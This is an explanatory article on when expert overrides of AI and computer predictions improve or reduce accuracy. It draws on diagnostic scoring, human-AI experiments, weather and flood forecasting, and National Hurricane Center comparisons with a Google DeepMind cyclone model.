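# Fields where experts who override AI predictions no longer improve accuracy

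## What an override is, and when an AI counts as efficient relative to people

An override is an expert's change to a machine's prediction. A forecaster who raises a computer model's temperature for tomorrow from 20 to 22 degrees overrides it, and so does a radiologist who recalls a patient whose scan the software had marked as clear. Law, professional custom and caution often leave the final decision to a trained person, who is expected to catch the machine's mistakes. In some fields experts' changes to the predictions of artificial intelligence (AI) now add little accuracy, or reduce it, while in others experts still do better than the machine. Much of the vocabulary comes from medical testing and from research that compared experts with simple formulas decades before modern AI.

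Experts often see machine output before they have settled on a view. Weather services call such output guidance, and the term also fits a risk score on a doctor's screen. An assisted expert sees the machine's prediction and then gives the final answer. An override is any final answer that differs from the machine's, even by half a degree in a temperature forecast. "AI alone" means the machine's prediction scored unchanged.

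### How researchers score predictions

Researchers need something to compare a prediction with before they can call it right or wrong. For tomorrow's temperature, they can use a thermometer. In medicine, they use a reference standard, which the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) describes as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition. Opinion and practice in the field determine which method that is, and it can be a poor one. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (2026), a review of software that looks for inflammation around the roots of teeth, mentions a label that picks up only 27% of the cases confirmed by tissue examination. The FDA also warns that two tests can agree and both be wrong. This matters for overrides because, when a panel of experts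 supplies the "true" answer, an AI that disagrees with the panel is marked wrong even when it is right.

Accuracy is the share of all calls that are correct, so it doesn't distinguish missed cases from false alarms. If one person in a hundred has a cancer, software that clears everybody is 99% accurate but misses every cancer. Researchers therefore report sensitivity, the share of true cases that a test flags, and specificity, the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. The software above has a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of 100%.

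Many systems produce a score instead of a yes or no, and whoever runs them picks a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more cases but raises more false alarms. The AUC ("area under the curve") summarizes performance across all cut-offs. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* describes it as the chance that a randomly chosen person with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A high AUC does not guarantee good calls at the particular cut-off a hospital uses, which are the calls doctors override.

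### Which comparisons a study needs

To measure how much experts and AI improve each other's accuracy, a study has to score the expert alone, the AI alone and the assisted expert. The effect of the overrides is the difference in accuracy between the assisted expert and the AI alone, because their answers differ only where the expert changed something. Many studies leave out the AI alone and report that assisted experts beat unassisted ones, which readers wrongly take as evidence that human oversight improved the result. A mediocre expert who copies a good AI most of the time will become much more accurate, even if every override makes the AI's answer worse.

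Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. People were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 73%. The AI's help therefore raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but their departures from its predictions left them 4 points below the AI alone. When the same experimenters used the same design for classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. This second result is an example of complementarity, in which an expert and an AI together are more accurate than either one alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) formally treats complementarity as a yes-or-no property of a team on a given task and dataset, so a team that has it for birds may well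 lack it for hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI overall are also better at deciding when to trust themselves, but the experiment did not test this hypothesis directly.

The hotel-review result is the more common of the two. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI and found that people with AI outperformed people without it by about half a standard deviation. Only 171 of those comparisons also scored the AI alone, which is necessary for judging whether overrides help. In that subset, the combination did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. These averages cover very different tasks and many participants who were not experts, and the experiments that scored the AI alone may be unusual in other ways, so they are weak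 evidence about any one profession.

A comparison with the AI alone can also favour the humans. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges deciding on cash bail saw a risk-score recommendation in only some hearings. They went against it in about a quarter of the cases where they saw it. Seeing the recommendation did not measurably improve their decisions, but following it automatically would have done worse than the judges did, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who would have stayed out of trouble. Because nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done if released without it, the study could estimate only a range for the comparison with the AI alone, though for some outcomes the whole range favoured the judges.

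### A worked example: 1,000 scans

Suppose an AI gives a yes or no answer on each of 1,000 scans and is right on 900 of them. An expert reviews the answers and reverses 60, fixing 25 errors but changing 35 correct answers to wrong ones.

| | AI was right | AI was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reverses the call | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Expert leaves the call | 865 | 75 | 940 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

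The final answers are right on 865 + 25 = 890 scans, and accuracy falls from 90.0% to 89.0%.

In general, if an expert reverses *n* of an AI's yes/no calls and the AI was wrong on *w* of them, the expert gains *w* correct answers and loses *n* − *w*, for a net change of 2*w* − *n*. Reversing calls therefore raises accuracy only if the AI was wrong on more than half of them. In the example above, the AI needed to be wrong on at least 31 of the 60 reversed calls for the expert to improve accuracy, but it was wrong on 25.

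This expert was a decent judge of where the AI was weak. The AI was wrong on 42% of the calls the expert reversed and on only 8% of those the expert left alone. The reversals still lowered accuracy, because they help only when the AI is wrong on more than half of the reversed calls. That threshold stays the same as an AI improves and makes fewer errors, so the expert has to find a group of mostly wrong calls among calls that are nearly all right.

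Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) measured the same quantities with real people in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 participants whether the prices of used cars were reasonable, and showed them advice from an AI that was right on 75% of the listings. Participants overrode 30.5% of the advice, made up of 20.8 percentage points where the AI was right and 9.7 where it was wrong. This left them right about 64% of the time, some 11 points below the AI alone. The AI was wrong on roughly a third of the calls they rejected, against a quarter overall, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out wrong advice. The participants had experience of buying or assessing used cars, but the researchers excluded professional dealers and appraisers, so the result can't be assumed to apply to them.

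The more-than-half rule needs adjusting when there are more than two possible answers, because an expert can then replace one wrong answer with another. In general, the change in accuracy is the number of errors fixed minus the number of right answers spoiled, divided by the number of cases. This formula comes from *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), which studies overrides by AI methods, not experts. An override of a numerical forecast helps if it moves the forecast closer to the actual value. For example, raising a temperature forecast from 20 to 22 degrees reduces the error only if the temperature turns out above 21.

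The rule also counts every mistake equally, which doctors do not. Suppose all 60 reversals in the example changed "clear" to "suspicious". The expert then found 25 patients whom the AI had missed but raised 35 false alarms, so sensitivity rose while accuracy fell. If a missed case is as bad as ten false alarms, this kind of reversal is the right decision whenever the AI has more than a one-in-eleven chance of being wrong, even if it lowers accuracy.

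### Efficiency relative to particular people

When expert overrides fail to improve accuracy, the AI may have no errors left that the experts could have predicted. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article by AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky written for Arbital and now on the Alignment Forum, defines this idea. An agent is efficient relative to you, within a domain, if it "never makes a real error that you can systematically predict in advance". Epistemic efficiency applies to estimates, such as forecasts and diagnoses, and means that you cannot predict the direction in which they will be off. Instrumental efficiency applies to strategies, such as moves in a board game, and means that you cannot think of a better way for the agent to achieve its goals.

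Let *A* be the AI's estimate, *Y* the true value, and *H* everything the people in question know beforehand. The AI is epistemically efficient relative to them if the expected error *Y* − *A*, given *H*, is zero.

An efficient AI can still make large errors. Yudkowsky's example is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. Nobody should expect even a superintelligence to know the exact figure, or expect to know in advance that its estimate will be 10% too high, because the superintelligence could use any reasoning that reveals the excess to correct the estimate itself. The same applies to less capable systems. Suppose an AI forecasts a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days, and 30 stay dry. The dry days count against it only if a forecaster could have picked out beforehand a subset of the 100 days, perhaps those with an east wind, on which it rains only half the time.

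Yudkowsky's main comparison is with short-term stock prices in heavily traded markets. These prices can be badly wrong and sometimes correct sharply, but Arbital's article denies that anyone can reliably predict 10% changes over a month in the stock prices of large American companies. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why with the case of an uncle who buys Nintendo shares because he likes Super Mario. The people selling to him have also heard of Super Mario. If they had not, the first fund to find out would have rushed to buy, pushing up the price until it reflected the news.

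The comparison with market prices is weaker for an ordinary AI. Traders make money by correcting errors in prices, whereas a doctor who spots an error by scan-reading software usually leaves the software unchanged. Yudkowsky assumes that a superintelligence can follow any line of thought that people can, but this can't be assumed of a system trained only on scans. Such a system may also lack contextual information, meaning facts that the expert has and the AI was not given, such as the patient's history. Its efficiency therefore has to be established by testing.

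Efficiency is also relative to a particular person or group. The stock market may be efficient relative to the uncle but not to a company insider. Yudkowsky wrote that an ordinary person should treat a chess program as efficient, but he did not extend this to a grandmaster with hours to think. Efficiency also depends on the domain, since an AI might make no predictable errors when forecasting tomorrow's temperature but many when forecasting tomorrow's fog. An AI can even beat every expert on average without being efficient, because it may still have a blind spot that all of them know about.

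In any field, whether experts' overrides raise accuracy is thus a separate question from whether those experts can predict the AI's errors. In the example of the 1,000 scans, the expert lowered accuracy by reversing 60 calls, but the AI was right on only 58% of those calls. If the AI had given them 58% confidence, the expert's selection added no new information. If it had given them 90% confidence, the expert could predict that it was overconfident there, so the AI was not efficient relative to that expert.

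Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, found a similar split in hospital records. They compared doctors' decisions to admit or discharge 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut against the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a simple formula with nine inputs. The doctors' decisions were right 55% of the time, while a rule that admitted everyone scoring above 7 was right 79% of the time. Much of that gap reflects the doctors' caution, as they admitted 99% of the patients who went on to need urgent treatment or come to harm, while the rule admitted 73%.

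The researchers then asked whether the doctors knew anything that the nine inputs left out. They matched patients into pairs with identical inputs and swapped the doctors' decisions within each pair. If the doctors had been adding only noise, the swaps should have helped about as often as they hurt. Across 1,000 pairs, 42 swaps made the decisions worse and 2 made them better. The doctors were therefore using information that isn't in the score, possibly including whether a patient takes blood thinners. No algorithm limited to those nine inputs could fully capture this information. The study did not test whether doctors who were shown the score would know when to override it.

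## Everyday weather forecasts and the people who edit them

Weather forecasters have edited computer predictions for decades, and they usually find out within days whether an edit helped. Weather services keep both the computer's numbers and the forecaster's, so researchers can check both against the same temperature and rainfall readings. In U.S. studies of ordinary temperature and rainfall, forecasters were generally more accurate than single computer models, but not more accurate than a statistically corrected average of several. Most of that evidence predates AI weather models, which entered routine forecasting only in the past few years.

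### How a forecast is made

A weather forecast starts with a physics model, a program that divides the atmosphere into a grid, takes in current measurements and calculates step by step how air, heat and moisture will move. The studies below use two American models, the Global Forecast System (GFS) and the North American Mesoscale model (NAM), and the model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Weather services also run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions, which produces a set of forecasts called an ensemble. The ensemble's average usually has smaller errors than a single run because the errors of the individual runs partly cancel out.

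Models also repeat their mistakes. If the grid is too coarse to contain a certain valley, for example, the model may be too warm there on every clear night. Statistical correction removes errors of this kind by comparing past forecasts with the weather that followed. The traditional American method, model output statistics (MOS), uses equations fitted to past forecasts and observations. A simpler method keeps a running estimate of the bias at each place. Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014), in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, give the formula that this national forecasting centre in Maryland used:

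*new bias* = (1 − *w*) × *stored bias* + *w* × *latest error*

The latest error is the forecast minus the actual value, and *w* is its weight, which the centre set at 2%. The computer subtracts the new bias from the next forecast. If a model has been 4 degrees too cold all winter, the stored bias is −4 and the correction adds 4 degrees. If the model's cold bias then disappears on the first day of spring, the stored bias shrinks by only 2% a day. After 30 days it is −4 × 0.98³⁰, or about −2.2, so the correction still adds about 2.2 degrees to forecasts that are no longer too cold. With a larger *w*, the correction would adapt faster but also react more to random daily errors.

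The next step is to blend several corrected models, often giving more weight to those that have been accurate recently. Then a forecaster edits the result. At the Weather Prediction Center in 2012, temperature forecasters chose the blend's weights themselves and could then change the values at 448 points around the country. Software spread those changes over the rest of the map.

### Forecasters against an average of four models

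*Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics* (Baars, Mass and Albright) compared official forecasts for 30 US stations with model output statistics (MOS) from four models, and with a plain average of the four, from July to early November 2003. The forecasters' average temperature error was 2.35°F (1.3°C), lower than the 2.56°F for the best single model's MOS but slightly higher than the 2.29°F for the four-model average.

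| Average error, °F | Forecasters | Averaged MOS |
|---|---|---|
| First day's high | 2.04 | 2.10 |
| First night's low | 2.26 | 2.10 |
| Second day's high | 2.51 | 2.52 |
| Second night's low | 2.60 | 2.43 |
| Days when the temperature changed by 10°F | 3.64 | 3.48 |
| All forecasts | 2.35 | 2.29 |

The average was also more accurate than the forecasters on the chance of rain. Baars and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower scores are better, and the forecasters scored 0.094 while the average scored 0.090. The forecasters also did no better than the average when the weather changed sharply from one day to the next, which is when many meteorologists expect experience to matter most.

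These gaps are small. The study covers four mostly warm months and reports no significance tests. The researchers calculated the average themselves, so the forecasters may not have seen it, and the result doesn't show how they would have edited it.

In the same study, averaged MOS forecasts of the first day's high were slightly too cool in summer and slightly too warm from mid-September. The official forecasts followed the same pattern with somewhat less bias. Baars and colleagues took this as evidence that the forecasters relied heavily on MOS but were aware of its biases. If they were right, the forecasters could predict the direction of some of its errors, so averaged MOS was not efficient relative to them. The forecasters were slightly more accurate than averaged MOS on daytime highs, but they were less accurate on overnight lows, and by a larger margin.

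### Heavy rain and large temperature changes

Novak and colleagues had a much longer record. They mainly tested how well the Weather Prediction Center predicted where at least an inch (25 mm) of rain would fall on the first day of the forecast. They used the threat score, which is the share of places where that much rain was both forecast and fell, out of all the places where it was forecast or fell. A perfect forecast scores 1. It is hard to predict where heavy rain will fall, and the GFS scored only 0.14 in 1993 and 0.25 in 2012.

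Over those two decades, the forecasters' scores were 20–40% higher than those of the NAM and the GFS. They were 5–15% higher than the European model's between 2008 and 2012, and that lead nearly doubled over the period. At its long-term rate of improvement, the GFS would have needed about 13 years to reach the forecasters' 2012 level.

The forecasters had an advantage over each model because they worked with later information. They issued the overnight forecast at 10:00 UTC, seven hours after the NAM results came in, five after the GFS results and three after the European model's. They could look at newer observations and compare all three models. Beating any one model shows that an assisted expert can improve on a single source of guidance, which is a modest achievement for someone who has several.

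Novak and colleagues therefore added a harder comparison, an automatic product that combined many models and was ready about an hour before the forecasters' deadline. It gave more weight to a smooth average of all the runs where the models disagreed, and to a few detailed runs where they agreed. It then corrected the rainfall amounts for known biases and adjusted them for mountains. In 2012 the forecasters' scores for an inch of rain were statistically indistinguishable from this product's on both the first and third day. The same was true for three inches of rain, which the researchers used to represent extreme events.

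On temperature, the forecasters did worse against the best guidance. Their forecasts of daily highs three to seven days ahead had errors 4–5% smaller than those of MOS, even though MOS came out four hours later. But on days five to seven, the bias-corrected average of the European ensemble was significantly more accurate than the forecasters. The raw ensemble had arrived nine hours before they issued their final forecast. They would have done better on those days by copying the corrected average than they did with their own blends and edits.

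The best evidence for overrides in the study comes from large changes. When forecasters moved a temperature only slightly from the MOS value, they reduced the error by about 5%. When they moved it by more than 8°F (4.4°C), which they did rarely, they reduced the error by about 15% and usually moved it in the right direction. This is compatible with the 2003 finding by Baars and colleagues, who looked at days when the temperature changed sharply. Novak and colleagues tested overrides more directly by selecting forecasts according to how much the forecasters had changed them. However, the MOS in this test came from the GFS alone, so a forecaster could make a large and successful change just by following the European model. The researchers wanted the test repeated against better guidance before anyone drew a firm conclusion.

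They suggested that large changes might still help in unusual weather, such as a freeze late enough to kill crops, because statistical correction works on recurring errors and there is little data for correcting forecasts of such events. They advised forecasters to start from the best guidance available and depart from it only with high confidence. They also cautioned that two years of data on two kinds of forecast could not settle the forecaster's role in general.

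### The National Blend of Models

The National Weather Service has since made a corrected blend, the National Blend of Models (NBM), the starting point for its forecasts. It introduced the NBM in January 2016. Huntemann, Plumb and Ruth, who worked on the blend's verification, compared the second version's forecasts for July to October 2016 with the official ones, which forecasters had edited. The two were about equally accurate on temperature.

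Their comparison also shows that results can depend on what the forecasts are scored against, even for something as easy to measure as temperature. A forecast map can be scored against readings at weather stations or against an "analysis", a computer's estimate of the actual conditions at every point on the map. Huntemann and colleagues found that the NBM scored better than the official forecasts against the analysis, but the NBM's bias correction trains it to match that analysis. The NBM scored less well against the stations than against the analysis, whereas the official forecasts did equally well against both. Novak and colleagues had scored their temperature maps against a similar analysis, which their bias correction also used, so the corrected European ensemble may have had a small advantage there too.

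Forecasters now edit much less. Manikin and Rudack's *An Overview of the National Blend of Models (NBM)* (April 2026) says that the blend serves as the official gridded forecast for days four to seven over the mainland United States. The Weather Prediction Center makes "only minor edits", in consultation with local offices. Local offices still make their own changes for the first three days, though the National Weather Service plans a national process for those days too. According to its *NBM Webinar Notes* (2026), the long-term aim is for forecasters to spend less time on routine adjustments and more on high-impact weather and on advising those who have to act on it. This decision about how to use forecasters' time doesn't prove that their edits had stopped helping.

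The NBM also relies on human judgment. For temperature, the computer tracks each model's errors over roughly the past 60 to 120 days, corrects for them and gives more weight to the models that did best. It can't do this for snow accumulation or visibility, because no good analysis exists to score the models against. For these, forecasters and researchers agreed on fixed weights, a process that Manikin and Rudack call "very subjective". Comparing a forecaster's snowfall predictions with the NBM's therefore partly means comparing the forecaster's judgment with that of the experts who set the weights.

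Version 5.0, which went into service on 5 May 2026, was the first to include AI weather models. NOAA's *National Blend of Models (NBM) Upgraded to Version 5.0* (2026) lists one American and one European system among the new inputs. These models learn from records of past weather instead of solving physics equations. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) puts the European system, AIFS, 12 to 24 hours ahead of ECMWF's physics model in the medium range, so its six-day forecast is about as good as the physics model's forecast for five or five and a half days.

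That comparison is between two models, so it does not show whether a forecaster could improve on the AI's output. When Germany's weather service introduced its own AI model, AICON, its forecasters compared it with other models almost daily. They judged its rain forecasts as good as those of ICON, the service's physics model, but found that it underestimated the heaviest rain in a few extreme cases, as other models did. *AICON* (2026) reports these findings as impressions, without quantitative measures, and does not score any forecaster's edits. Forecasters' changes still need to be tested against the most skilful guidance, as Novak and colleagues proposed, when that guidance includes AI.

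### A temperature error in the blend

An error in the NBM in 2026 is a small test of whether forecasters can tell when the guidance is wrong. Manikin and Rudack explained in their April talk that when the first heat wave of the year approaches, the blend's correction is still based on errors from late winter and spring. If the models were too cold then, the correction makes an already hot forecast hotter. The slow-moving bias in the worked example above has the same cause.

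The blend adjusts temperature forecasts by quantile mapping, which finds where a forecast value ranks among a model's recent forecasts and replaces it with the value of the same rank among the conditions that occurred. In one example for wind, it changes 11.2 metres per second to 12.47. The method has little data at the extremes, which is where the first heat wave of a season falls in a sample drawn from spring.

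On 28 July the weather service changed the correction method to address "anomalous" temperatures and dew points, especially between seasons and near coasts and the Great Lakes. According to the National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-70* (2026), the correction now gives less weight to older days and includes the current forecast in its sample. It applies quantile mapping from the 2nd to the 98th percentile, instead of the 10th to the 90th, and uses a simple average correction outside that range. The service also dropped one Australian model from the temperature blend.

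The developers thus knew of a seasonal problem more than three months before the fix. By then some forecasters were also lowering temperatures in the blend that they thought too warm, although the warmth may have had other causes. On 19 May a forecaster in San Francisco judged the NBM "a bit too warm" for the coming weekend and lowered the forecast slightly. The National Weather Service's *Area Forecast Discussion* (2026) cites a deepening layer of cool sea air and onshore wind as the reason, but notes that temperatures might turn out warmer after all.

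In Fairbanks, Alaska, the forecasters were slower to act. A reader of a local weather blog complained that nights kept falling to near freezing when the official forecast had been much warmer. In response, Richard (2026), in *Surprise Frosts in Fairbanks*, found that errors in the forecast lows were larger than in any other May in records going back to 2009, mostly because the forecasts were too warm. The official forecasts had closely followed the NBM, and forecasters seem to have started lowering them only on 25 May. The comparison is rough because the forecasts cover the whole metropolitan area, while the readings come from the airport. Richard also did not measure how much the later edits helped.

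Still, a warm bias that lasts for weeks is predictable. The NBM was probably not efficient for May nights in Fairbanks, relative to anyone who tracked its recent errors. The forecasters' accuracy suffered there because they overrode the guidance too little, which an average over all their edits would not show.

### Flood forecasts in California and Nevada

Forecasters have a better record on floods. In *The Value of Forecasters-in-the-Loop in Real-Time Flood Forecasting*, Tran, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared machine learning with the system used by the California Nevada River Forecast Center, where forecasters run models of how water moves through a river basin and adjust the results as rain and river readings come in. The comparison covered 50 locations from 2012 to 2022, with forecasts from 1 to 96 hours ahead.

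The forecasters' system was better than the machine-learning models at predicting river flow and warning of floods, even when the researchers gave the models the weather that actually occurred and the forecasters used weather forecasts with known biases. Its advantage was greatest at longer lead times. According to a summary in Eos, an earth science news magazine, machine learning could do better at very short range, but its accuracy then fell quickly.

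Tran and colleagues credit the forecasters' expertise, since people can recognize when a model has gone wrong or a rainfall estimate is poor. That is plausible, but the study compares forecasters using a physical model with machine learning alone. It doesn't score the physical model alone, so it's unclear how much of the advantage came from the forecasters' changes and how much from the model. The forecasters also didn't edit the machine-learning predictions. The result is good evidence against replacing this system with the machine-learning models in the study, and weaker evidence that forecasters would improve those models' output.

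### The New York blizzard of February 2026

A blizzard hit the northeastern United States on 22 and 23 February 2026 and left nearly 20 inches (50 cm) of snow in Central Park. Commentators soon disagreed about whether AI or traditional models had forecast it better. Bloomberg Law's *AI Lost Out to Traditional Models in Forecasting NYC's Blizzard* (2026) favored the GFS, a traditional model that had consistently predicted a major storm while AI models were less certain. Sutherland (2026), in *How AI Beat the Old Guard*, pointed out that five days before the storm, the AI model AIFS had predicted significant snow for New York while ECMWF's physics model showed no storm.

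Both accounts are right about the comparison they make. The Eyewall's *Recapping the mammoth Blizzard of 2026* (2026), a review on a weather site, compared several models over several days. It found that the AIFS forecast missed the storm again on the night of the 17th and didn't fully recover until Friday the 20th. Even so, AIFS settled on the right forecast sooner than the European physics model and predicted the amount of precipitation somewhat better. The GFS did best overall, although it predicted too much precipitation. In this one storm, then, the AI model did better than one physics model and worse than another.

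The forecasters doubted the GFS, the model that turned out to be right. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance magazine, reports that many waited until Friday afternoon to announce that parts of New York might get more than a foot of snow. They distrusted the GFS because of its past performance and because no other model predicted such a severe storm. Unlike hurricanes, which spend days approaching land, storms of this type often form and strike within 24 hours, and the local office did not want to raise a false alarm.

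Those were reasonable grounds for caution. If a model with a poor record is usually wrong when it disagrees with the others, discounting it will improve forecasts over many storms but fail badly in some. A blend has the same weakness. According to the National Weather Service's webinar notes, the NBM mutes signals of major events from individual models "by design". A forecaster could improve on it by recognizing when the lone model is right. To find out whether forecasters can do that, researchers would also have to count the storms that a lone model predicted but that never came.

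## Hurricane forecasts by people and by Google DeepMind

Researchers can already compare expert forecasters with one of the best AI models on the same hurricanes, which they can't yet do for everyday weather. The National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues official forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific and scores them after each season. In 2025 its forecasters began using AI models, including one from Google DeepMind. That season the DeepMind model usually predicted a storm's path more accurately than the official forecast did, but not its strength.

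### How the NHC writes and scores a forecast

Every six hours during a storm, a forecaster predicts its position and maximum wind speed at eight times between 12 and 120 hours ahead. *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) explains that some model runs finish too late to be used. A forecast that starts from conditions at 12:00 UTC goes out at 15:00, but the American GFS model doesn't finish its 12:00 run until about 16:00. Forecasters therefore use its 06:00 run, after software has shifted the predicted track and winds to match the storm's observed position and strength at 12:00. They also have blends of several models, called consensus products. One of the best is HCCA, which weights the models and corrects for their biases.

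The forecaster then chooses a track, often by blending some of these products. In July 2026, for example, a National Hurricane Center forecaster combined a simple consensus with the DeepMind model to forecast the track of a tropical depression near the Gulf coast. A forecaster who overrides the DeepMind model may therefore only be giving some weight to another model.

After the season, the NHC compares each forecast with its "best track", a reconstruction of the storm's path and strength that its own staff draw up from all the observations. The track error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions, in nautical miles (1.85 km each). The intensity error is the absolute difference between the predicted and actual maximum wind, in knots. The best track involves some judgment, and because it smooths out short wobbles, it can put a hurricane's centre 5 or 10 miles from where observers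 saw it. This hardly matters for three-day forecasts, which miss by about 80 nautical miles, but it matters more for 12-hour forecasts, which miss by about 20.

Errors also depend on how hard the season's storms were to predict. The NHC therefore calculates skill, the percentage by which a forecast improves on a simple baseline:

*skill* = 100 × (*baseline error* − *forecast error*) / *baseline error*

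For tracks, the baseline is a statistical model that uses the behavior of past storms and the motion of the current one, but no information about the surrounding atmosphere. In the NHC's comparison of Atlantic forecasts for 2025, the baseline missed by 191.0 nautical miles at 48 hours and the official forecast by 49.2. The official forecast's skill was 100 × (191.0 − 49.2) / 191.0, or about 74%. A perfect forecast would have a skill of 100%, and a forecast worse than the baseline has negative skill.

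### DeepMind's cyclone model

Large air currents steer a hurricane, and global models with a coarse grid predict those currents well. A hurricane's strength depends on much smaller processes around its core, so forecasters have relied on detailed regional models to predict it. *WeatherNext* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a single AI model that predicts both a storm's path and its strength. The developers trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and on records of nearly 5,000 past storms. It starts from current conditions around the world and predicts the weather and the storm's development step by step for up to 15 days.

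The model works on a 28 km grid, far coarser than the regional models' grids, and its developers don't fully understand how it predicts intensity so well at that resolution. One 15-day forecast takes less than a minute on a Google AI chip, so the developers can run large ensembles, with 50 forecasts at a time in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. The NHC's comparisons use the ensemble average, labeled GDMI.

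On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026) gives the model's average five-day track error as 230 km, against 370 km for the European Centre's physics ensemble. These tests compared the model with other models, not with human forecasters. Two people who wrote the NHC's 2025 verification report also co-wrote DeepMind's paper, as did James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief who compiled the 2026 figures below. The model's main evaluators are therefore not independent of its developers, although calculating the errors involves little judgment.

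### The 2025 season

Cangialosi and colleagues' report gives these average track errors for the official forecast and the DeepMind model on the same forecasts:

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 36 | 41.9 | 34.8 | 35.2 | 34.5 |
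| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 60 | 62.2 | 50.8 | 46.7 | 42.0 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

(Errors in nautical miles.)

In the Atlantic, the model's errors were 15–18% smaller than the official forecast's from 24 to 72 hours. Cangialosi and colleagues describe the model as slightly better from 12 to 72 hours, which is an understatement for most of that range. The gap looks smaller when expressed as skill, because both forecasts were so much better than the baseline. At 48 hours the official forecast had a skill of 74% and the model 78%, though the model's error was 16% smaller. At four days the two were almost equal, and at five days the official forecast was a little better.

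In the eastern Pacific, the model and the forecasters were about equally accurate up to a day and a half ahead. Beyond that the model was more accurate, with track errors 27% smaller at four days and 22% smaller at five. Even so, the forecasters' own track errors there that year were the lowest on record at every range from 24 to 120 hours.

In 2025, the forecasters' Atlantic tracks up to four days ahead were more accurate than those from HCCA and every other product in the comparison except the DeepMind model. Over 2023–25 as a whole, they were only about as accurate as the best consensus products, much like the temperature and rainfall forecasters who could match a corrected blend but not beat it. The hurricane forecasters may have beaten the consensus in 2025 partly because they could now use the DeepMind model's forecasts.

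The intensity results were closer and more favourable to the forecasters. In the Atlantic, the model's errors were smaller by 0.5 to 0.8 knots from 36 to 60 hours, while the official forecast was better by 1.0 knot at 12 hours and 1.5 knots at five days. At the other ranges, their errors differed by no more than 0.1 knots. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was better at every range, by 0.7 to 2.7 knots. This suggests the model was not efficient relative to the NHC's forecasters on intensity there.

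The comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific because DeepMind's model was not yet available. In the eastern Pacific, it covers 180 of the season's 262 forecasts at 12 hours and only 49 at five days. Forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm often share the same errors, so these counts overstate the number of independent tests, and the report gives no significance tests. Some AI models' forecasts also arrived late during 2025. It is unclear how often the forecasters had seen DeepMind's latest track when they chose a different one.

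Some press accounts did not distinguish between track and intensity forecasts. *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), an article from the Miami television station Local 10, says in its subheading that DeepMind is "topping even official National Hurricane Center predictions" for a second season. In 2025, DeepMind's model beat the official predictions on track at most forecast ranges, but not on intensity. EconoTimes understated the model's Atlantic track advantage by calling it small.

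### The 2026 season

Franklin's preliminary figures for 2026 run to 6 September and combine the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific. According to Local 10, the DeepMind model's track errors were smaller than the official forecast's, by up to 30% at five days. The two were about equally accurate on intensity, and HCCA was better than either. Hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported in his newsletter that the model was still ahead on track in mid-October. The NHC published its 2025 verification at the end of March 2026, so its own figures for the 2026 season will probably appear in spring 2027.

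The 30% lead does not show that the gap has widened since 2025, because it is an average over three regions and the Pacific was far busier than the Atlantic. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts ten named storms and one hurricane in the Atlantic, while WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026) counts 20 named storms and ten hurricanes in the eastern Pacific. In 2025, the model's five-day forecasts were already well ahead of the human forecasts in the eastern Pacific and slightly behind them in the Atlantic.

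The 2026 figures are nevertheless a better test of overrides, because forecasters were by then using the model's tracks regularly. In August, for instance, the National Hurricane Center kept its track for the storm Iselle very close to those of both HCCA and DeepMind. The official tracks were still less accurate on average than the model's own, so blending the model's tracks with weaker guidance evidently added more error than it cancelled.

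### Hurricane Isaias

Isaias, the only Atlantic hurricane of 2026, formed in the southern Gulf in early October. The physics models predicted that it would hit Louisiana or Mississippi, while the AI models predicted a stronger, faster storm that would reach Alabama or the Florida Panhandle. *Tropical Storm Isaias* (2026), from the storm-tracking site Atmostorm, reports that early on 7 October the official forecast put the storm near Mobile, Alabama, by Saturday. Isaias came ashore on Friday night at Destin, Florida, about 150 km east of Mobile.

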